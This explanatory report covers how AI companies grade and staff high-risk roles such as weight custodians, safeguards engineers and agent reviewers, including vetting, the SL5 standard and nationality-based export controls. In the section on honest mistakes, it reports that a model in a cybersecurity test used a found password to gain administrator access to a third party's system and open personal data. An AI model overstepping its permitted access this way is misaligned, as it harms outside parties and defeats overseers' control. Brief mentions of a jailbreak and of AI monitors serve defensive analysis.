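# Criteria for access to high-risk AI deployment, red-teaming and oversight roles

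## The roles, the risks and the two ways of deciding

A high-risk role is a job whose holder could cause serious harm through an AI system, deliberately or by mistake, or fail to prevent it. Such roles exist at companies that build advanced AI models and at organisations that test, buy or supervise them. For example, one employee can copy a model, and another can switch off the safeguards that keep it from helping a user make a weapon. Some of these roles exist to prevent harm, and in those the risk is that the holder does not notice it or does not act. Access criteria are the conditions an organisation sets for holding a high-risk role. They apply to employees, outside testers, customers who receive a model with fewer restrictions, the human overseers that some laws require, and AI systems that do the same work.

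An organisation can exclude a whole category of candidates from a role, or it can test each candidate against a standard. The two methods can lead to opposite decisions about the same person.

### Six roles around one company

This section uses the example of a company that trains a large language model, sells access to it, and also uses it to run agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Six roles in or around this company are high-risk.

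- The weight custodian runs the storage that holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights has the model, so the custodian could give it away or leave it where a thief can reach it.
- The safeguards engineer maintains the filters and the training that keep the model from answering dangerous requests, and can lift them for a test, for a customer, or for private use.
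- The capability tester measures how far the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, which means drawing out the most dangerous answers it can give.
- The agent reviewer watches what an agent does, approves or refuses its riskier steps, and can halt it.
- The outside red-teamer is not on the payroll. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm, and the work requires access to the model, often before its release.
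- The AI monitor is itself an AI system. It processes a record of another system's actions and flags or blocks those that look harmful.

A job title is a poor guide to what its holder can access. Five people familiar with OpenAI said in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) that the company stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights. By these accounts, an ordinary engineer there had far less access than a weight custodian, but much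 more than the title suggests.

Companies have begun to tie access to each employee's role. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in 2025 that it would introduce "multiple clearance levels" and "per-role permission sets", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. The draft SL5 security standard goes further by sorting posts at an AI company into five Sensitivity Levels.

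### How a bad appointment does harm

The most familiar case is theft, in which the holder copies weights, code or plans and passes them on. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against the theft of weights and other intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

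A saboteur damages the model or the controls around it instead of stealing the model. A safeguards engineer could build in a gap that only an accomplice knows about, or an agent reviewer could approve a step they should have blocked. Either act would look much like a mistake afterwards, which makes sabotage harder to prove than theft.

Misuse occurs when someone in one of these roles uses the model's abilities for private ends. A capability tester, for example, already has access to a model that answers dangerous questions and could use the answers in a real attack. Controls against copying the weights would not prevent this.

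People in these roles can also cause harm through honest mistakes. In its filing for a share offering, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. An outside testing partner had left internet access on despite instructions to turn it off. Hindustan Times reports that one model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password, gained administrator access to a third party's system, changed settings there and opened an individual's personal data. Anthropic also told investors that its safeguards might be "inadvertently disabled", in the words of NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Even a careful reviewer can act too late, because agents may delete data or complete a payment "before effective intervention is possible", according to the filing, as quoted in NDTV's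 *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*.

The work can also harm the person who does it. A red-teamer who spends weeks getting a model to describe torture may suffer for it, whether or not anyone else is harmed.

Specialists disagree on how much of this counts as insider risk. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what personnel security can teach about AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They add that the definition works equally well for an AI system if "entity" replaces "person". Theft, sabotage and misuse fit that definition, but the testing partner's slip does not. Britain's authority on personnel security used a similarly narrow definition until 2023, when it began to count everyone who has or has had authorised access as an insider. The wider definition is more useful for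 appointments because it covers slips like the testing partner's as well as betrayal. Insider risk here therefore means the risk that someone with legitimate access uses it, knowingly or not, to do harm.

### A recording device and false applicants

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications. Prosecutors allege in the complaint that he hid the recorder around 28 September and that he had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. His trial should begin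 on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to seek a delay.

The charge is narrower than much of the commentary on it. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, and prosecutors did not explain in the complaint why he might have wanted the recordings (The Korea Times, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). They later told the court in a memorandum that he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI venture in Saudi Arabia (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). In November, however, they said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. The judge released him on a $1 million bond and remarked, "There is no spy story that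 we are talking about right now." At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of the engineer's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* relays both statements from New York Times reporting.

No court has tested any of this yet. If the allegations are true, an employee gained access to conversations that his job gave him no right to hear, simply because he worked in the building. Either way, somebody put a recorder in a room where executives met, and OpenAI estimates that it stayed there for about two days.

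In the same share-offering document, Anthropic stated that it had been, and expected to go on being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes the sentence and reports that the company has also hired people with a background in US intelligence to look for threats among its own employees. Companies that sell shares to the public have every reason to err on the side of listing too many dangers, as an expert on such offerings points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But most risk factors describe what might happen, and Anthropic was reporting something that had already happened. It did not say in that sentence how many applicants there were, who sent them, or whether any of them got a job.

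### Four criteria

Organisations use four kinds of criteria to fill high-risk roles. Two of them, exposure and demand, describe the role, and a company can work them out before anyone applies. The other two, vetting and competence, describe the candidate.

Exposure has two parts. Access exposure is the harm that a role's access puts within its holder's reach. Worker exposure is the harm that the work can do to its holder. Demand is what the work requires of its holder in attention, judgement, endurance and emotional load. Vetting means checking a person's identity, history, ties and conduct to judge whether that person can be trusted with access. Competence is the demonstrated ability to do the task, including knowing when to intervene. At the imagined company, two of the roles come out quite differently:

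| Criterion | Weight custodian | Agent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Could give away the whole model; the work itself is harmless | Could let through whatever damage the agent is able to do; may have to read disturbing material |
| Demand | Careful routine, with few urgent decisions | Long stretches of watching, then a quick judgement |
| Vetting | Deep checks on identity, finances and ties to rivals or governments | Checks in proportion to what the agent can reach |
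| Competence | Can secure the storage and recognise a suspicious request for a copy | Can recognise a harmful step and halt the agent in time |

Strength on one criterion does not make up for weakness on another. The engineer in the OpenAI case has a degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a master's from Berkeley and past internships at Meta, Microsoft and SAP, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). That record is good evidence that he could do the job, but it has no bearing on whether he would stay out of a room that was closed to him. The testing partner that left the internet connection on is the opposite case. Its staff may have been entirely honest, and a deeper look into their finances would not have prevented this.

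The criteria do depend on one another in a different way, because access exposure determines how much vetting is worth the cost and intrusion, and demand determines which abilities a competence test should cover. A company that doesn't analyze the role will tend to vet everyone equally, which is too much for most staff and too little for the weight custodian.

Vetting results can also go out of date more quickly than results for the other criteria. Martin and Mercer write that personnel security aims to ensure that people with access are trustworthy "and remain trustworthy". Anthropic told investors that outsiders might put pressure on its employees after they join, and a check at hiring cannot rule that out. Martin and Mercer also concede that many established personnel security practices have only limited evidence behind them. A clean result is therefore better treated as somebody's judgement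 on a particular day than as a measurement.

### Class exclusion and the individual standard

Class exclusion closes a role to everyone in a category, such as contractors, AI systems or people of a particular nationality, without assessing them individually. An individual standard is a requirement that each candidate must meet, whatever their group.

Suppose the imagined company needs a weight custodian and closes the post to foreign persons. Under US export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used this law in June 2026 to restrict two Anthropic models. One applicant, Inês, is a Portuguese engineer on a work visa who has run secure storage for the company for six years, and thorough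 checks have found nothing against her. The other, Daniel, is a US citizen who concealed a paid contract with a competitor and cannot account for two years of his working life. Class exclusion on its own rejects Inês and lets Daniel through, while an individual standard does the reverse.

The company could apply both rules and give the post to neither of them, but it would still have to decide who belongs to the class. CBS News reports that the engineer in the OpenAI case is a Saudi national who became a permanent resident of the United States in September 2020, and that prosecutors acknowledged he had no criminal record. Neither a bar on foreign persons nor a criminal record check would have kept him out. A bar on non-citizens would have, but it would also have excluded every other permanent resident. Deeper vetting might have turned up his contacts abroad, but having such contacts is not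 an offence, and an assessor would have had to decide what they meant. Even a conviction would not show which rule is better.

An example with invented numbers compares class exclusion with individual vetting. Suppose 1,000 people apply for high-risk roles, 200 of them belong to the excluded class, and ten of the 1,000 are dangerous, four inside the class and six outside it. Class exclusion stops four dangerous applicants and turns away 196 sound ones. If the company instead vets everyone, and vetting catches 60% of dangerous applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, it stops six dangerous applicants and turns away about 50 sound ones. Using both rules stops between seven and eight dangerous applicants and turns away about 236 sound ones.

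More generally, let *c* be the share of dangerous applicants who belong to the class and *s* the share that vetting catches. Class exclusion stops more dangerous applicants than vetting only if *c* is greater than *s*. Using both stops a share of *c* + (1 − *c*)*s*, provided vetting works equally well inside and outside the class. The case for exclusion is therefore strong when dangerous applicants are concentrated in one class and vetting is poor at identifying them, and weak when they are spread out or vetting is good. The number of sound candidates that exclusion rejects depends mostly on the size of the class.

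Both *c* and *s* can fall once an opponent knows the rule. If a company bars certain nationalities, a foreign intelligence service can recruit someone who holds an acceptable passport, which lowers *c*. If the company vets applicants, the service can choose a recruit with a spotless past or coach one for the interview, which lowers *s*. The false identities that Anthropic described get around both rules, because the applicant claims to belong to a group that the company admits and the assessor checks somebody else's history. Under either rule, the company has to establish who the applicant is before it can rely on anything else it learns about them.

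## Grading a role by what it can reach

Position designation means grading a job by the access it gives, regardless of who holds it. The grade determines how thoroughly to check candidates, what they must sign, and which rooms and systems they may enter.

### From permissions to a grade

A grader starts by listing what the role allows its holder to read, change, export or switch off. The grader then estimates the worst damage the holder could plausibly do with those powers, on purpose or through neglect. The worst case matters more than the most likely one because someone who misuses access on purpose can choose the most harmful way to use it. The estimate determines the role's grade, which determines the checks required. If the company starts with the person instead, it may grade a trusted colleague's job too leniently.

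The US government has long worked this way. NIST, the federal standards agency, publishes a catalogue of security controls. Under control PS-2, an organisation assigns a risk designation to every position, sets screening criteria for the people who fill it, and reviews the designation at an interval it chooses. The method behind PS-2 comes from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. OPM's *Position Designation Tool* explains that an official goes through a position's duties in four steps, and the result determines the level of investigation.

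*Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, sorts national security posts into three grades by the damage they could cause. Noncritical-sensitive posts could cause significant or serious damage, critical-sensitive posts "exceptionally grave" damage, and special-sensitive posts "inestimable" damage. These terms are too vague to settle a hard case, so the regulation's list of examples is more useful. Critical-sensitive posts include those whose holders can act "independently without detection" to compromise critical infrastructure, and those whose holders can exploit biological agents on their own. They also include some auditors, whose neglect or inaction could cause damage on the same scale. A post can receive this grade without involving classified information, so the method is easy to apply to AI companies, where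 most secrets are commercial.

Officials using an older edition of the government's worksheet, *Position Designation of National Security and Public Trust Positions* (2010), scored each kind of public-trust duty by the damage that misconduct could do, with 50 points for severe damage, 15 for moderate and 1 for limited. They then adjusted the total for the programme's scope and the amount of supervision. A final score of 50 or more meant high risk, 16 to 49 moderate, and 15 or less low. A few duties were automatically high risk.

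Suppose a post scores 50 points because it has one severe duty in a government-wide programme. If its holder works with little or no supervision, the score stands and the post counts as high risk. Close technical supervision takes off 15 points, which makes the post moderate risk.

Supervision should lower a role's grade only if the supervisor can stop or undo a bad act and understands the work. An engineer can reverse a harmful change to a filter the next day, but nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights, so a review that only discovers the theft afterwards should not lower the grade. OPM's current glossary defines close technical supervision as continuing review by a technical expert. It classes occasional review by a superior who probably lacks the relevant expertise as "limited or no supervision", and approval by a manager who signs whatever the engineers submit belongs in that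 category.

### The SL5 standard and its five tiers

The SL5 standard applies the same method to AI companies. Its name comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the US research institute RAND defined five security levels for organisations that develop AI. The levels describe a company's defences as a whole, not individual jobs. A company at the top level, Security Level 5, could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to reach that level, with personnel security as one part.

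In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) consider attacks comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They wrote version 0.1, dated March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that drew on about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government security and data-centre operators. The acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but do not imply endorsement. The draft sets a goal for 2028 or 2029 and does not describe any company's current practice. The team is still prototyping mock SL5 data centres with AI companies, according to *Guy*, MATS's profile of one of its researchers.

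Under the draft, a company gives every role a Sensitivity Level from SenL-1 to SenL-5. The level depends on the role's access to security-critical infrastructure and to "covered models", which are models the company has decided need SL5 protection. Thiergart and colleagues describe only the two ends of the scale. SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is the role of weight custodian. The detailed definitions and the rules for borderline cases are in a separate document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework of November 2025. The draft gives an address for it on the task force's website, but it is unclear whether the full framework is public.

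The draft does list what people must accept at each level.

| Level | Obligations |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Standard non-disclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also gives notice of travel and acknowledges the two-person approval rule |
| SenL-5 | Also follows special protocols for custodians and accepts restrictions after leaving |

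Higher levels require deeper background checks and closer monitoring. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal-record checks to close observation of what custodians do on the most protected systems. No level excludes a nationality. One of the draft's open questions is how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard.

The strictest rule covers entry to Red Zones, the hardened areas where a company may store or process its protected information. Only SenL-5 holders may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs a SenL-5 holder to escort them throughout, and the company logs everything they do.

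This rule fits badly with the tiers. The protected network carries everyday model development as well as the weights, and every point of access to it lies inside a Red Zone. Taken literally, the draft would require an all-day escort for a SenL-4 researcher who never handles the weights. The company could avoid that by raising the researcher to SenL-5, but the grade would then overstate the role's access. A revision may have eased the problem. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* links vetting to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, the inner areas where systems work directly with the weights. That would be a better threshold, but the text apparently comes from a later web edition that survives on an unofficial host, and the task force would need to confirm it.

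### Changing the job instead of the person

A company that cannot find enough people for its highest grade can redesign some posts to require a lower grade. The simplest change is to give fewer people access. Another is to split authority so that nobody can do the most dangerous things alone.

Thiergart and colleagues use two forms of split authority. Two-person integrity requires two authorised people to be physically present, while dual authorisation requires two people to approve an operation. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce this cryptographically by giving each person only part of a secret. The draft relies on dual authorisation partly because private companies have limited means of vetting people against sophisticated adversaries.

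To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20 people can each copy the weights alone, and one person in 500 would steal them given the chance. The chance that at least one of the 20 is a thief is about 3.9%. If the company cuts the group to four, that falls to about 0.8%. If it keeps all 20 but requires any two of them to act together, a theft needs two thieves, and the chance that the group has at least two is about 0.07%.

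The last figure is too optimistic, because it holds only if thieves appear independently and an honest colleague always notices. A spy who has recruited one custodian may recruit another, and a tired colleague may approve a request without reading it. To make collusion harder, NIST suggests that organisations consider rotating the people who give approval. It also advises them to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals where public safety depends on an immediate response. At the imagined company, an agent reviewer should therefore be able to halt an agent without a second approval, even if starting it took two.

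Logging is weaker than either of these changes because it records an act without preventing it. It still deters people who expect someone to read the logs, and it helps a company undo reversible damage.

Technical barriers can remove a power altogether. In the SL5 design, researchers may run experiments on the wider protected network, but only tested and cryptographically signed code may run inside a Weight Enclave. The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection carries 100 kilobytes a second (both figures are invented), copying them out would take about 230 days. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled on a limit. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, so the people who handle the media and the keys would need high grades. Because a redesign can move exposure to another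 post as well as reduce it, a grader has to check whether other posts have become more exposed.

### Walls inside the office

AI companies already use separate work areas, though most public information about them comes from press reports. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to a Financial Times report that Constantin summarises. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules.

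OpenAI's restrictions go back to at least 2025, when it limited sensitive projects to staff it had formally "read in", according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. It developed some of those projects on isolated, offline systems. The arrangement frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* adds that the company put fingerprint scanners around its offices and required approval for outside connections.

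These measures were in place more than a year before OpenAI staff found the recorder in an executive conference room. Whoever left it there either had permission to pass the barriers or found a way around them. Compartments reduce the number of people who can reach a given secret, but they depend on the company choosing the right people for each one.

### Five posts, graded

The imagined company from the previous section can now grade five of its posts. The SL5 draft describes only the top and bottom of the scale, so the grades in between are judgements.

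| Post | What its holder can reach | Worst plausible damage | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office coordinator | Reads room bookings and visitor lists | Tells an outsider who is meeting whom | SenL-1 |
| Agent reviewer | Approves or halts an agent that edits internal code | Lets the agent plant a flaw | SenL-3 |
| Capability tester | Questions a model that has no safeguards; cannot copy it | Passes on help with a biological weapon | SenL-4 |
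| Safeguards engineer | Switches off live filters; exports weights to a test machine | Gives away the model | SenL-5 |
| Weight custodian | Controls the storage and releases copies | Gives away the model | SenL-5 |

The capability tester is the hardest role to grade. A tester carries away only some answers, which an attacker would still have to turn into a weapon, while a thief with the weights can keep asking questions indefinitely. That is a reason to grade the tester below the custodian, though a grade based only on the number of possible deaths might put the tester higher. SenL-4 seems defensible, but it depends on how good the answers are, so the company should revisit the grade with each new model.

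The safeguards engineer is at SenL-5 only because they can copy the weights to a test machine without anyone else's approval, which they do to retrain the model's refusals. Suppose the company removes this power. The engineer now submits code, which a custodian and a second person must approve. After testing, the code runs where the weights are stored, and the engineer receives only the test scores. The company also cancels the engineer's old credentials and wipes the test machine, since a copy left there would make the change pointless.

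The grader then goes through the list again. The engineer can no longer read or export the weights but can still switch off the filters on a model that customers are using. Doing so could help a great many people do harm before anyone noticed, so the role drops only to SenL-4. If the engineer also needed a colleague's approval to change the filters, SenL-3 might be reasonable.

The change takes a lot of work and lowers the engineers' posts by only one grade. But if the company has 12 safeguards engineers and four custodians, it cuts the number of SenL-5 posts from 16 to four. The custodians then have to approve every retraining run, and they may start approving requests too quickly if they receive many.

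### Access that a grade can miss

A role's grade can become out of date when the access of the person holding it changes. For example, an engineer might join a project for two weeks, receive access to its files, and still have that access a year later. A grader who works from the written job description won't see this. Thiergart and colleagues call for a review every year and after any significant change in duties or access, but the second kind of review happens only if somebody notices the change. A company could instead link grading to the system that issues permissions, so that a new right to export weights or disable a filter stays inactive until someone has regraded the role.

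US federal rules are more lenient. Under eCFR's *Designation of public trust positions and investigative requirements*, a person whose public-trust post moves to a higher risk level may stay in it, and the agency should start any deeper investigation within 14 days. That may be tolerable for many government jobs, but a weight custodian could copy a model well before the investigation began, which is why the SL5 draft requires compensating controls while vetting is under way.

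Permissions can also be more dangerous in combination. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, according to prosecutors, the engineer in the recorder case used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to find internal documents on executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and on who was likely to attend meetings with ministers there. A grader who considered each document alone might think it harmless. But a tool that searches all of them at once gives its user a much fuller picture, even if it opens only files the user could already read.

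The same problem exists in the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which someone extracts data by combining operations that are each authorised, and they write that current AI chips lack a mechanism to prevent them. The 2010 government worksheet would have handled such combinations poorly because officials added up the points for separate duties. Two limited duties contributed only 2 points before the adjustments, even if together they made serious harm possible. For example, the right to edit code and the right to approve edits are each fairly safe as long as different people hold them.

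A grader should therefore ask what the holder could do with every permission at once, including those of any AI agent acting on the holder's behalf. Specialists seem to regard controlling agents' permissions as urgent. The industry leaders, officials and other experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among all the priorities they considered.

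### Grades that suit the grader

Managers sometimes misgrade a role on purpose. A manager with a vacancy to fill has a reason to grade it too low, since a lower grade means fewer checks and an earlier start date. Managers may also grade a role too high, to add prestige to a team or to spare its members an escort under the Red Zone rule. Grading too high subjects people to intrusive checks that their work does not justify and spreads investigators' time over more cases, though it looks like the safer error.

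Commercial pressure probably pushes AI companies to grade roles low. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that they have quickly added thousands of employees. According to The Indian Express, Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security.

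Government departments separate the person who proposes a grade from the person who checks it. At the US Department of Commerce, the hiring manager completes the designation and the human resources office validates it, according to the department's *Position Sensitivity* page. Under department guidance, personnel officers should also compare each grade with those of similar posts and raise any disagreement with the official responsible. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can issue unfavourable audit findings or withdraw an agency's delegated authority if the agency does not follow the standards.

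The SL5 draft provides no outside body of this kind for posts. The company assigns its own grades, and its chief security officer or site security manager also certifies its protected facilities. Thiergart and colleagues question whether private certification of facilities gives meaningful assurance, and the same doubt applies to grades. An outside assessor could test the grades by regrading a sample of posts from their actual permissions, without seeing the original grades or the names of the people who hold the posts. If most of the company's grades were lower than the assessor's, that would suggest the company had graded for convenience. The assessor would need to know the systems well enough to see what the permissions allow.

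## Closing roles by nationality

Even an accurate grade does not determine who may hold the post. In June 2026 the US government barred every foreign person from two AI models, a class exclusion it withdrew 18 days later.

### The June 2026 letter

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, Just Security, 2026) cites a report by The Information that US officials had floated barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, the most capable ones. Industry opposition kept the proposal out of an executive order on AI that the White House released on 2 June.

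On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos models, whose hacking abilities it had previously warned about. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those working in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. American customers lost access too because Anthropic could not block only foreign persons at such short notice, as the law firm Mayer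 Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, after Amazon raised the matter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic replied that the technique it had reviewed found only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) relays a claim by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, that officials told Anthropic's chief executive to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the chief executive refused. Both accounts concern a product's safeguards. Anthropic's foreign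 staff also lost access, though neither account includes any accusation against them.

Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June. Organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5. In the passages Axios published, he cited appropriate safeguards against diversion, meaning the transfer of a model to a user who should not have it. An engineer's access now depended on their employer, and those passages include no test of the individual. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

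On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, including for foreign staff, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes how Fable 5 returned the next day with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions in July. The department never published the order in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

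Four members of the House of Representatives had meanwhile written to Lutnick to ask for the facts behind the order, the criteria for lifting it, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its legal authority. Khawam and Schnabel point out that lifting the controls resolved the issue only for these two models, so the government could take similar action against any company's next model.

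The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relies on Axios' anonymous sources, reports that a government review process that began in August limits AI company employees' use of a new model for 30 days while officials examine it. As described, the limit applies to both American and foreign staff. This is hard to check because the administration had still not released the framework in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

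In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, formally rescinded a 2025 rule on the spread of AI. This removed a control on the weights of the most advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That control had exempted some releases to foreign persons inside the country, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The replacement restricts advanced chips, largely by where a company or its parent is headquartered, so it does not distinguish between employees by nationality.

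Pressure to exclude foreign nationals has continued elsewhere. A bill introduced in the House on 13 August would stop the government's National Laboratories from admitting certain foreign nationals, according to AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026). After the arrest at OpenAI, the head of the advocacy group Humans First also raised concerns about foreign nationals at AI companies, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*.

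### Why showing can count as exporting

The legal basis for restricting what foreign staff can access predates the AI industry. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items with possible military uses, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's country of nationality. If a chip manufacturer needs a licence to send a process recipe to India, it also needs one before letting an Indian engineer on a work visa read the recipe in Texas.

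The rule works best when the information already exists. Someone at the chip manufacturer can read the recipe, decide whether the regulations cover it, and put it in a folder that only certain people can open. An AI model is harder to handle this way because it can generate new controlled information, even in response to a question that looks harmless. The company cannot classify an answer before the model writes it, and the employee who asked receives it at once. The same model also writes much ordinary code and correspondence that no regulation covers.

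A government can respond by controlling either the model's answers or the model itself. Khawam and Schnabel argued in earlier work that some answers already count as controlled technology, and that which ones do must be decided case by case. Controlling answers leaves most work open to everyone, but someone has to recognise a controlled answer. Controlling the model is much simpler to apply to staff, but a foreign engineer then needs a licence even to have it correct a spreadsheet.

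Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed the models under export controls, which Mayer Brown considers novel in two ways. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Most customers use a model this way, by sending questions to a company's computers.

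The rules on remote access to chips have since changed. BIS used to advise that a company renting out computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November rule makes a significant exception to that advice. BIS had earlier pressed Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The rule therefore shows that officials want to control remote use, but it does not settle whether the June order was lawful.

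Employees often work with internal models that are more capable and less restricted than the public version, so they are more likely than customers to receive an answer containing export-controlled information. Even if a court decided that remote access is not an export, a company would still have to consider what its foreign staff could get the model to produce.

### What a technology control plan does

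Companies that handle controlled technology have long managed foreign staff through a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may see what and under which conditions. Defence contractors, chip manufacturers and research universities use these plans. According to Khawam and Schnabel, BIS looks for six elements in a plan, which might work as follows at the imagined company from the earlier sections.

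- **Management commitment.** A senior executive signs the plan and can delay a project that breaks it. Without that authority, a product team with a deadline could ignore the rest.
- **Physical security.** Weapons-related tests take place in a separate room, and the screens there are not visible from outside.
- **Information security.** The company restricts internal models by role and records what each employee asks and what the model answers. An ordinary access log would show only that someone had opened the model.
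- **Personnel screening.** The company establishes each employee's citizenship and immigration status, checks names against government lists, and looks more closely at people in sensitive roles.
- **Training.** Staff learn that a question can produce a controlled answer, and that they should stop and report it instead of forwarding it to a colleague.
- **Self-evaluation.** Auditors compare the records with the plan, look for people who have kept access they no longer need, and report violations.

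Recording the answers is the main adaptation to AI. It deters misuse and gives the company evidence if it decides to disclose a violation to the government. But the export happens when the employee sees the answer, before an auditor reads the record. For the most dangerous subjects, the company would need to keep the employee away from the model or have a cleared colleague check each answer before the employee sees it.

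Some roles will still require a licence. If Lin, a Chinese engineer at the company, wants to join a project that uses controlled chip designs, the company must submit an individual application with her résumé. Officials then assess the risk of diversion. They can approve the application on condition that she works under the control plan, but the company must keep her off the project while the application is pending. Inês, the Portuguese engineer who applied to be weight custodian, may avoid this procedure because some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries. Khawam and Schnabel note that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

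### The case for exclusion

A good argument for closing a role by nationality is that a foreign government can coerce even loyal staff, for example by threatening an engineer's parents or refusing to let a sibling leave the country. The engineer may have been honest when hired and may hate what they are being asked to do. Vetting is bad at preventing this because it mostly examines the candidate's own history, and the pressure may come years later. States do target companies, and the chief executive of Strider, a business intelligence firm, says they target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries, according to Constantin.

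Foreign records are also harder to check. An investigator in California can call a former employer in Ohio and request court files there, but officials in a country whose government wants the model may withhold records or supply false ones. A clean report from there is weak evidence, and spending more on the investigation may not improve it.

This matters for the numerical example in the first section, which assumed that vetting works equally well inside and outside the excluded class. Let *c* again be the share of dangerous applicants who belong to the class, and let *k* be the share of that group that vetting catches. If a company already vets everyone, adding the exclusion stops a further *c*(1 − *k*) of all dangerous applicants.

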